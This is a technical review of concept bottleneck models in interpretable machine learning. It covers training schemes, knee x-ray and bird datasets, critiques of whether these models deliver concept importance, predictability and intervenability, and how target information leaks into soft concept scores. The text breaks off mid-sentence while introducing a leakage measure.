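# Do concept bottleneck models deliver concept importance, predictability and intervenability?

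## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it meant to provide?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first uses an input, such as an x-ray, to predict a set of concepts that people chose and named in advance, such as "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". It then uses those concepts to predict the target, such as the severity of a patient's arthritis. The concepts form the bottleneck because the second step gets information about the image only through them. Researchers in interpretable machine learning took up the design because an ordinary neural network predicts severity directly from pixels, without intermediate values labelled in terms a doctor would recognise.

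*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and introduced it with the example of a radiologist who grades knee x-rays with the help of a model. She might ask whether the model gave a high grade because of a bone spur, and what it would have predicted without one. An end-to-end network gives her no way to ask either question. With a bottleneck model, she can read the predicted concepts, overwrite any she disagrees with, and let the second step compute a new grade.

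Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals already used this two-step approach, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate, and the approach came to be seen as sacrificing accuracy for interpretability. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed a simple way to return to it by resizing one layer of any neural network to one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each neuron towards its concept. The concepts must be labelled in the training data, but the trained model needs only the image.

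*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred works on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images. The early models relied on expert labels for their concepts, while many of the newer ones take them from language or vision-language models.

### Two halves, three ways to train them

The input is $x$, the vector of $k$ true concept values is $c$, and the target is $y$. The concept encoder $g$ maps $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to a target prediction, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. The loss $L_Y$ measures the error on the target, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on concept $j$, and $i$ indexes the training examples. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to fit $g$ and $f$.

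Independent training fits each half separately, and both learn from true concept values:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\big)$$

Sequential training uses the same encoder but fits the label predictor on what that encoder puts out:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)$$

Joint training fits both halves at once:

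$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The concept weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily concept errors count in training relative to target errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes a standard end-to-end network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

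The target influences the encoder only in joint training. Errors on $y$ flow back through $f$ into $g$, so the encoder learns to output whatever concept scores reduce the combined loss. In the other two schemes, the encoder is trained only to predict the concepts.

The schemes also differ in what the label predictor receives. When the concepts are grades, as in the x-ray task below, the encoder outputs predicted grades. When they are yes/no attributes, as in the bird task, it outputs a logit for each concept, an unbounded number $\ell$ that $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts into a probability.

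| Training | What $f$ receives in training | What $f$ receives in use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values (for birds, 0 or 1) | The encoder's predictions |
| Sequential | Predicted grades or logits from a finished encoder | Predicted grades or logits |
| Joint | Predicted grades or logits from an encoder that is still learning | Predicted grades or logits |

Every training scheme therefore leaves the label predictor with some inputs that differ from its training data. An independently trained predictor learns from true concept values but receives the encoder's imperfect predictions when the model is used. If the predictor is trained sequentially or jointly, it learns from the encoder's output, and the mismatch arises when a person enters a true value.

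### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two datasets, and most of the later argument concerns the same two.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who have the disease or are at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 images from 4,172 patients, and each image shows one knee at one visit. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' usual measure of severity. The concepts are ten ordinal grades given by radiologists: four for bone spurs, four for sclerosis (hardened bone) and two for narrowing of the joint space, spread over the inner and outer sides of the knee. Each image has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same severity can have different concepts. Radiologists use these features directly when they assign the severity grade, which makes the task unusually well suited to a concept bottleneck model.

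The study recorded most of the concepts only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following an earlier analysis, set the missing values to zero. The concepts could then hardly separate grade 0 from grade 1, so the researchers merged those two grades, which shortened the scale from 0–4 to 0–3. They also dropped eight of the initial 18 concepts, each of which was absent in at least 95% of the training data.

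The bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the standard visual benchmark for these models in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The task is to name the species. For each photograph, one crowdworker, not a bird expert, had marked 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The marks were noisy, since one person might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crow photographs were marked as showing black wings, all of them were given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112.

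The resulting labels are class-level, so all images of a species share one concept vector, whether or not the wing is visible. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions when parts are hidden or when members of a species differ by sex or age. How much harm this shortcut does is discussed later.

### The starting figures

Koh and colleagues used a ResNet-18 image network as the encoder and a small three-layer network as the label predictor for the x-rays, and an Inception-v3 network and a single linear layer for the birds. They chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The loss sums over the 112 bird concepts, so a $\lambda$ of 0.01 still gives the average concept error a weight of about 1.1.

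The table gives their test errors. For x-rays, the error is root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true values. For birds, it is the share of wrong answers. Koh and colleagues rescaled the x-ray concepts, so the x-ray concept errors are in standard deviations. A standard model doesn't produce concept scores, so its concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the network's internal activations after training.

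| Model | X-ray severity (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck models predict the target as well as the standard model does, and the sequential and joint models do slightly better. On the birds, the bottleneck models are two to seven percentage points less accurate. Koh and colleagues concluded that bottleneck models are competitive with standard ones and saw no trade-off between target accuracy and concept accuracy.

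In the bird columns, the joint model predicts the concepts about as well as the other two (3.1% wrong against 3.4%), yet its species error is more than four points lower. Koh and colleagues explain the general advantage of joint training by saying that it lets the model refine its concepts to suit the task. Critics went on to ask, more or less, whether a refined concept is still the concept on the label.

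Koh and colleagues reported two benefits besides accuracy. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, and bottleneck models made fewer errors than a standard model when image backgrounds were misleading. To test the effect of backgrounds, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background in training and reshuffled the backgrounds at test time. The standard model then got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50% of the time.

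### What passes through the bottleneck

Later work turns on a few distinctions about what the label predictor is allowed to see.

A soft concept is passed on as a continuous score, which Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe as a real number expressing confidence that the concept is present. A hard concept is a yes or no, and the simplest way to get one is to threshold the probability at 0.5. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead average the label predictor's output over the possible yes/no combinations, weighting each by the probability the encoder gives it. They train the encoder and the label predictor independently on true values, as Koh and colleagues do in their independent model. The two models differ mainly in use, when Havasi and colleagues' label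 predictor never receives a fractional score. Most published models use soft concepts, according to Knab and colleagues. The worry with soft concepts is leakage, where a score carries information beyond what the true concept carries.

A complete concept set captures everything in the input that bears on the target. The term goes back to Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, who used it for something a little different: how far a set of concepts suffices to explain the predictions of a given network. Havasi and colleagues define the stricter property in terms of mutual information $I$, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. The set is complete when $I(y;x\mid c)=0$, so that someone who knows the concepts learns nothing more about the target by looking at the image. They also turn it into a score,

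$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

which is 1 for a complete set and 0 when the concepts are useless for the target. With an incomplete set, a model that honestly keeps to its concepts must lose accuracy against one that sees the whole image.

Two designs try to avoid that loss. A hybrid model adds unlabelled units beside the concepts, and these learn during training whatever other information helps predict the target. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a related idea, a direct side channel from input to target, but they noted that the channel may also carry information about a concept, so a person can no longer change that concept cleanly.

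The other design is the concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* to let each concept carry more information. It computes two vectors for every concept, $\hat c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for "absent", and derives from them a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present, which a person can read. The label predictor receives the mixture $\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows that it is present, the expert can set $\hat p_i$ to 1, and the label predictor then receives only the "present" vector for that concept.

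### The 2021 critique and its three goals

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) were early to ask whether concept bottleneck models work as intended. They presented their short paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, at a workshop on responsible AI at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They tested the models for three desired properties, using the same two datasets and values of $\lambda$ as Koh and colleagues.

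The first is interpretability, which they define as "being able to note which concepts are important for the targets". Predictability is "being able to predict the targets from the concepts alone". Intervenability is the ability to "replace predicted concept values with ground truth values to improve predictive performance".

Interpretability and predictability have narrower meanings here than usual. Interpretability means concept importance, or how much each concept contributes to a prediction. A model could show its user a readable list of concepts and still fail if the weight it gives them is wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues fault a model for predicting the target from something other than its concepts, so predictability means that the prediction depends only on the concepts, not that it is accurate or that the set of concepts is good enough. The architecture does not guarantee this dependence,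 because although the label predictor receives only concept scores, a score may contain information beyond its concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues attribute the list to Koh and colleagues ("As per Koh et al."), but Koh and colleagues give no such list. The closest thing in their introduction is a set of research questions: whether interpretability reduces accuracy, whether interventions help and concept accuracy predicts that they will, and whether the training method changes the outcome. They do call intervention a central claim. They present prediction through the concepts alone as a feature of the architecture, built into $f(g(x))$. Their account of interpretability is counterfactual: one changes a concept, watches the prediction, and concludes, for example, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the narrow joint space. They do not promise to rank concepts by importance.

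The three desiderata are the critics' summary, and other researchers list the benefits differently. Havasi and colleagues name two, explanation through the concepts found and the chance to intervene, and Saralajew and colleagues describe two similar promises. Knab and colleagues list three, with debugging as the third. Every list includes intervention. The critics' summary still seems fair, because a model has to meet its first two goals to answer the radiologist's question about why the grade was high. If the score for bone spurs carries other information about the knee, she can't learn from it how much the spurs mattered.

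Margeloiu and colleagues make their strongest claims about joint training, which they argue falls short on all three goals. They say that the importance of individual concepts in a jointly trained model does not match their true importance for the target, that the model does not always predict from the concepts, and that it may not be intervenable. For the last point, they rely on intervention results published by Koh and colleagues. They are less consistent about sequential training. In their list of contributions, they say that it fails to meet the goals, as joint training does, but they name only the joint model in the conclusion of their main argument. They suggest that independent training may be the only variant that achieves all three goals.

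Their last claim applies to every variant. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a score, to see which parts of the bird photographs joint and independent models used for each concept. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. They concluded that the learned concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and that this calls into question the usefulness of concept bottleneck models in their current form.

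## Is the target predicted from the concepts alone?

Margeloiu and colleagues tested predictability by removing concepts. No single feature of a knee determines how severe its arthritis is, so a model that relies on its concepts alone should do much worse when it has only one of them. If it does nearly as well as before, the remaining concept score must carry extra information about severity, because the label predictor in a bottleneck model has no other input.

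They ran the experiment on the knee x-rays. For each of the three training methods, they trained ten models, one per concept. Each model predicted its concept from the x-ray and then predicted severity from that concept. For the joint models, they kept $\lambda$ at 1, the value Koh and colleagues had chosen for models with all ten concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues compared these models with a concept oracle, which uses the independent model's label predictor but gives it the true concept values instead of predicted ones. The independent model computes $\hat f_{\text{ind}}(\hat g_{\text{ind}}(x))$ and the oracle computes $\hat f_{\text{ind}}(c)$, so they differ only in the label predictor's input.

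The table gives the errors as RMSE on the severity scale from 0 to 3, averaged over five random initialisations. The standard deviations were all below 0.01.

| Concept kept | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Concept oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
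| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Margeloiu and colleagues number the concepts without naming them. The numbering probably follows the list given by Koh and colleagues, which has five concepts for the inner side of the knee and then five for the outer side. The oracle's errors also differ between these two groups, ranging from 0.59 to 0.64 for the first five concepts and from 0.70 to 0.80 for the last five.

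### Why beating the oracle matters

On that numbering, concept 8 is the narrowing of the joint space on the outer side. The oracle is given the radiologist's grade for this narrowing and has an error of 0.78. The joint model has only its own estimate of the grade, but its error is lower, at 0.45.

If the encoder predicted the narrowing perfectly, the label predictor would receive the true grade, and its error would be at least about 0.78. If the encoder made random mistakes, the error would be higher. The joint model can reach an error of 0.45 only if its score differs between knees that have the same narrowing but different severity. The score must therefore reflect something about severity besides the narrowing.

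The argument can be made exact. With squared error, the best prediction from a concept $c$ is the average severity among knees with that value of $c$, and what remains is the spread of severity within each such group. If a score $\hat c$ depended on the image only through the true concept, plus some unrelated noise, then any label predictor $f$ would satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(\hat c))^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid c)\big].$$

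The oracle should come close to this lower bound, because it is a small network with one input that takes only a few values. An error well below the oracle's means the condition fails and the score carries information about $y$ that $c$ lacks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls this "task leakage" and defines it by $I(\hat c_j;y)>I(c_j;y)$, meaning the score for concept $j$ carries more information about the target than the true concept does.

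The joint models predict severity better than the oracle for every concept, with errors 0.11 to 0.36 lower. Their errors barely depend on which concept they keep. With concept 10, the oracle has an error of 0.80, one of its two highest, while the joint model has an error of 0.44, the lowest of any joint model. The standard network of Koh and colleagues, trained without concept labels, had an error of 0.441, so a joint model with one concept performs about as well as a network trained with none. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that in joint training "there is no concept bottleneck".

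### Surplus without joint training

They write that the other two methods, sequential and independent training, give models no incentive to learn the target before the concept layer, so these models perform similarly to the oracle. That's roughly true, but the sequential models have a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for concept 3. The margin averages 0.05 and reaches 0.09 for concept 6. Most of these differences are too large to come from the random initialisation. The independent models have a lower error than the oracle for six concepts, the same error for two and a higher error for two, though their average margin is only 0.01.

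By the argument above, these scores also contain information beyond the recorded concept, even though the encoder that produces them learned only to predict that concept.

Some of the surplus may be harmless. Radiologists grade bone spurs in whole steps, so a spur between grade 1 and grade 2 must be recorded as one or the other, while the encoder can output 1.6. A single radiologist also graded each concept other than joint space narrowing, and the encoder, having learned from thousands of x-rays, may smooth out some of that reader's errors. In both cases the score measures the spur better than the label does, and it would be odd to count that as a failure to predict from the concept. The x-ray oracle is therefore not a strict upper limit. Saralajew and colleagues give the same warning about their reference for the birds, the 37.5% accuracy that classifiers reach from true image-level concepts,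 because the labels are noisy and the visual evidence is graded.

But better measurement can't be the only explanation, because scores can also be useful when the true concepts carry no information about the target. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a sequential model to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a label predictor given the true values could only guess, and was right 50% of the time. Given the encoder's scores, it was right 69% of the time. The next section discusses how an encoder that has never been trained on the target can produce such scores.

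Independently trained label predictors can also be more accurate with predicted concepts than with true ones. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained a label predictor on the true image-level concepts of the bird photographs. It named 37% of the species correctly from true concepts and 47% from predicted ones. They describe the concept labels as noisy and incomplete. The result makes it hard to blame the training method every time predicted concepts outperform true ones. An independently trained label predictor never receives the encoder's scores during training, so it can't learn to decode extra information in them. It can only benefit when that information happens to push its prediction the right way.

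The joint models are therefore better compared with the sequential models than with the oracle. Both kinds of label predictor learn from continuous scores, so both can benefit from in-between grades and smoothed-out reader errors, but in joint training the errors on severity also shape the encoder. The joint models beat the sequential ones for every concept, by 0.07 to 0.31 and by 0.17 on average. That is nearly four fifths of their average lead over the oracle, and better measurement of the concept doesn't explain it.

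### What changes with all ten concepts

The order reverses in the last row of the table, where the oracle's error drops to 0.16 while the trained models' errors stay between 0.42 and 0.44.

The ten true grades almost determine the severity grade, as expected, since radiologists use those features to assign it. With all ten concepts, most of the trained models' error comes from estimating the grades from the x-ray. Adding the other nine concepts to a single one improves the oracle by 0.43 to 0.64, depending on the starting concept, but improves the joint model by only 0.02 to 0.08, because the joint model was already close to the best these networks achieve from the image.

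The surplus may still be present in this row, because the oracle comparison measures only a net result. A concept score can lose information about its concept through encoder errors and gain information about the target from elsewhere in the image. The comparison can therefore reveal a surplus only where the concepts are insufficient for the task. The surplus is easy to see when the only available concept is weak, since the encoder's errors then lose little information and the rest of the image can add a lot. With ten strong concepts, the errors outweigh any surplus, and a model with extensive leakage could have the same error as a model with none.

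With all ten concepts, the joint and sequential models have the same error, 0.42, so joint training gains no accuracy here. The joint model's scores may hold little extra information once they can represent severity directly, or each may hold a lot that the others already supply. Margeloiu and colleagues' figures are compatible with both explanations.

More encouragingly, the gap between 0.44 and 0.16 is also the most that correcting every concept could gain. The oracle with all ten concepts is the same as the independent model after a person has corrected them all, since both compute $\hat f_{\text{ind}}(c)$. Zabounidis and colleagues found a similar gap on the same x-rays when they treated severity as a classification task. Their independent model assigned the right grade to 69% of knees from its own concept predictions and to 96% after they replaced all ten with true values.

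### Is one concept a fair test?

Margeloiu and colleagues partly anticipate the objection that nobody would deploy a model that grades arthritis from a single feature. They accept that the ten concepts together capture the target well, but point out that a full set may be hard to obtain.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete. Labelling many concepts for every training example is expensive, and it's hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Generating concepts with a language or vision-language model doesn't remove the problem. The resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts miss something in the image.

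He also trained bird models with varying numbers of concepts. As the set shrank, the independent models, which limit task leakage, lost more accuracy than the others. With 22 of the 112 concepts, an independent model named 47.6% of species correctly. The accuracy gap between the methods therefore appears well before only one concept is left. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a reason to allow some leakage, which is a separate dispute. On predictability, the result supports Margeloiu and colleagues, because when the concepts are insufficient, the models that stay accurate use information from outside them.

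A later measure avoids one-concept models altogether. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, start from one finished model and rank its $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the target, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the target from the first $\ell$ concepts, one on the true values and one on the model's scores. They repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$ and combine the gaps in $F_1$, a measure of classification performance:

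$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{k\,Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\;0\big)$$

The constant $Z$ sets the maximum to 1. The measure applies the oracle comparison to growing subsets of concepts, starting with the weak ones, where a surplus is easiest to see. The formula counts a negative gap as zero, so the encoder's errors on the full set can't cancel a surplus found on a smaller one. The measure also doesn't require retraining the model or choosing a new $\lambda$. However, it uses new classifiers, so a high value shows that the scores contain extra information but not that the model's own label predictor uses it.

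Low leakage doesn't guarantee predictability either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more each predicted concept reveals about the target than the true concept does, then averages across concepts. In a single run, a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the target from the image rather than from its concepts.

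### The weight on the concept, and whether the model learned it

A more serious objection is that Margeloiu and colleagues did not vary $\lambda$, although they acknowledge that their results depend heavily on it. Koh and colleagues chose the value of 1 for a ten-concept model, in which information about severity can spread over ten scores and a separate penalty keeps each score close to its concept. In a one-concept model, a single penalty has to counteract the target's full influence.

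A rough calculation shows how weak that single penalty can be. For concept 8, the joint model's squared error on severity is lower than the sequential model's by $0.75^2-0.45^2=0.36$. With $\lambda=1$, joint training therefore reduces its total loss as long as the squared error on the concept rises by less than 0.36. Koh and colleagues' sequential encoder had an average concept error of 0.527, or 0.28 when squared. An increase of 0.36 would bring the squared error to 0.64, which is an RMSE of 0.80. Because they had standardised the concepts, always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1. Joint training could therefore have raised the concept's error about halfway to that level and still have reduced its total loss. This estimate is only a ceiling and uses test errors and an average over concepts, so the actual increase may have been much smaller.

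Margeloiu and colleagues do not report concept accuracy for the one-concept models, so a reader can't tell whether the joint model with concept 8 still predicts joint space narrowing or now detects severity instead. Predictability fails in both cases, since the prediction draws on something other than the concept. If the model no longer predicts the concept, the usual check of concept accuracy will reveal this, and a larger $\lambda$ may fix it. But that check will miss the problem if the model still predicts the concept well and carries the extra information alongside it.

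Mahinpei and colleagues produced a clear example of the undetected kind, using artificial data. They drew three independent random numbers for each case and defined three concepts by whether each number is positive. The target is whether at least two of them are. They then trained a joint model with labels for only two of the concepts. If those two agree, they determine the target; otherwise it depends on the third, which is equally likely to be true or false. A model given only the true values of the two concepts therefore can't exceed 75% accuracy or an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). A network trained on those values reached exactly these figures.

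The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999 on the target. Its two scores still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so they encoded the concepts and a good deal of extra information. The weight $\lambda$ mattered here too. Mahinpei and colleagues tried five values from 0.001 to 10. Accuracy stayed above 90% for every value up to 0.1, but with a large $\lambda$ it fell well below that of an ordinary network. The scale of $\lambda$ doesn't carry over from this toy problem to x-rays, but the result shows that a model can encode this much extra information and still predict its concepts well.

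Together with the x-ray table, this is strong evidence that joint training violates predictability when there are too few concepts for the task. The x-ray evidence against sequential training is much weaker, because better measurement of the concept could explain a margin of 0.05. The digit experiment is a better reason for concern. Independent training satisfies predictability best, because its label predictor can't learn to use information in the scores beyond the concepts. It's still unclear whether predictability holds for the model that Koh and colleagues proposed for x-rays, which is trained jointly on all ten concepts, because the oracle comparison loses its power in that case.

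## How does information about the target get into a concept score?

A joint model can predict its concepts well and still pass a good deal of extra information to the label predictor, as the two-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues did. One score can carry both the concept and the extra information because a yes/no concept determines only whether the score falls above or below 0.5. The label predictor receives the exact score, which can vary on either side of 0.5 with something other than the concept.

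### Four targets in one score

Suppose a target $y$ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and a yes/no concept $c$ has no bearing on it, so each value of $y$ has a probability of one quarter whether or not the concept is present. The encoder can recognise both $c$ and $y$ in the input, and it outputs these scores:

| | $y=0$ | $y=1$ | $y=2$ | $y=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
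| Concept present | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every score for an absent concept is below 0.5 and every score for a present one is above it, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the eight scores are all different, so a label predictor that has learned the table can recover the target every time. If it knew only whether the concept was present, it would have to guess the target and would be right 25% of the time.

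Joint training has a reason to produce such a code. For a yes/no concept, the usual concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the truth. If the concept is absent and the score is 0.1, the encoder gives the truth a probability of 0.9, and the loss is $-\ln 0.9=0.105$. Both rows of the table have the same average loss:

$$\tfrac14\left(-\ln 0.9-\ln 0.8-\ln 0.7-\ln 0.6\right)=0.299.$$

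Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Clean scores of exactly 0 and 1 would have zero concept loss but would give the label predictor no information about the target. The predictor could then do no better than assign each target value a probability of one quarter, for a target loss of $\ln 4=1.386$. With the coded scores, the target loss can fall to zero. The code therefore gives a lower joint training loss whenever $0.299\,\lambda<1.386$, or $\lambda$ is below about 4.6.

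Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the birds, so a code confined to a few of the 112 scores adds very little to the training loss, only a hundredth of the concept loss it causes.

A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty on the code, but closer spacing reduces it. If the scores run from 0.01 to 0.04 and from 0.96 to 0.99, the average concept loss falls to 0.025, and the code still lowers the joint training loss for any $\lambda$ up to about 55. In theory, for any $\lambda$ there is a spacing narrow enough for the code to lower the joint loss. In practice, the label predictor must learn to tell the levels apart, and noise in the encoder blurs levels that are very close together, so a large $\lambda$ probably discourages the code more than this arithmetic suggests.

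This model misses all three of the goals that Margeloiu and colleagues set. It fails on predictability because it predicts the target perfectly while the concept contributes nothing to the prediction. It also fails on concept importance. The concept's true importance for the target is zero, but its score is the label predictor's only input, so any method that divides the credit among the inputs has to give it all to this concept.

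Intervenability depends on what the label predictor does with values it has never received. Suppose it picks the target whose level is nearest to the score. A person checks the concept and enters its true value, 0 or 1. The nearest level to 0 is 0.1, and to 1 it is 0.9, so the model predicts $y=0$ whenever the concept is absent and $y=3$ whenever it is present. The entered value has replaced the score that encoded the target, so accuracy drops from 100% to 25%, even though the encoder had the concept right and the person entered it correctly. No model using only the concept's true value could exceed 25%, so the drop shows how much of the earlier accuracy came from leakage.

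Trained networks produce similar codes, although less tidy ones. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025) trained models on two yes/no concepts and a target that is true when at least one of them is. A joint model with soft concepts and $\lambda=1$ had essentially the same concept accuracy as a model with hard concepts, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the target. At $\lambda=0.01$, the distribution of those scores looked more like the target's than the concept's.

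### Codes that nobody trained for

In the four-value example, the encoder learns the code because it lowers the target loss. Sequential training removes that incentive because it finishes training the encoder before using the target. Mahinpei and colleagues still found leakage in sequential models, and its cause is geometric.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The inputs are points on a plane, in four clusters. Each side of a roughly horizontal line has one cluster near the line and one further away. The concept is which side of the line a point is on. The target differs between the near and far clusters on each side, and is set so that knowing the side doesn't help to predict it. An encoder that learns only the concept gives more extreme scores to points further from the line, so the four clusters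 get four different levels of score, much as in the table above. A label predictor that compared each point with its nearest neighbours got 85.6% of the targets right from these scores, and 49.5% after Lockhart and colleagues thresholded them.

The same thing happened with the handwritten digits, where a model could tell odd from even 69% of the time using scores for "is a four" and "is a five", although the data contained no fours or fives. The encoder had learned to give every image a low score for "four", but how low depended on the shape of the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores for "four" and "five" correlated with an image's position along the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67). That position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test, though they describe the missing digits as threes and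 fours, and got 67.3% accuracy from soft scores and 50.5% from thresholded ones.

In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the concepts are relevant to the target but don't determine it. Each input has two features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two target classes cuts across the concepts. A network given the true concepts predicted the target with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9%, although its encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. That is close to the 99.3% of a network that used the two features directly. Plots of the scores showed that the encoder had only mildly distorted the original plane, so the model could still learn the target boundary. With a sigmoid on the encoder's outputs, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and the target were the same in both versions, so the six-point drop is due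 to this design choice and not to how the concepts relate to the target.

Better training of the encoder wouldn't remove this kind of leakage entirely. An ideal encoder outputs the true probability that a concept is present given the image, and that probability differs between images in which the concept is equally present. If most photographs of a swimming species hide its legs, a middling score for leg colour is evidence for that species. Lockhart and colleagues built a similar dataset, in which the concept can't be determined for one of the two target classes. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with thresholded ones. They consider this a good use of uncertainty, which they think a model should keep. It's hard to object to in a case like theirs, but it is still leakage on a strict definition, because the true leg colour doesn't carry that information.

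Concept scores can carry information about the target even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and divided the space of pixel values with random flat boundaries. Each boundary defined a concept, which an image had if it fell on one side. They trained sequential models to tell odd digits from even ones using increasing numbers of these concepts. Accuracy with soft scores approached the 99% that a similar network reached from the raw pixels, and it was higher than accuracy with yes/no values for every number of concepts tested.

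The yes/no values of the random concepts also became more useful as the number of concepts grew, which Mahinpei and colleagues take as a sign that leakage may affect hard concepts too. This seems too broad a use of "leakage". A random cut usually puts more of some digits on one side than on the other, so its true value carries information about the digit, and a model that uses it is relying on its concepts. The problem is that those concepts mean nothing to a person. Hard concepts can, however, leak through the encoder's mistakes. If an encoder gets wing colour wrong mainly for one species, its yes/no outputs carry information about the species that the true wing colours lack.

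*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart to the random-concept experiment. It treats each image as a point in $d$-dimensional space, where flat boundaries can separate the classes. With on the order of $d$ random concepts, the classes remain separable from the concept scores with high probability. This is because each soft score records how far the image lies along one direction, and scores along $d$ independent directions determine all $d$ coordinates. A longer list of concepts may bring the set closer to completeness, but it also lets the scores carry more of the input, whatever the concepts are called.

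### Putting a number on leakage

Accuracy on the concepts can't measure any of this, so several groups have turned to information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $y$, and the conditional entropy $H(y\mid a)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average for someone who knows $a$. The mutual information is the difference:

$$H(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y),\qquad I(a;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid a).$$

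Parisini and colleagues define two scores from it. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ compares how much its predicted score $\hat c_i$ and its true value $c_i$ reveal about the target:

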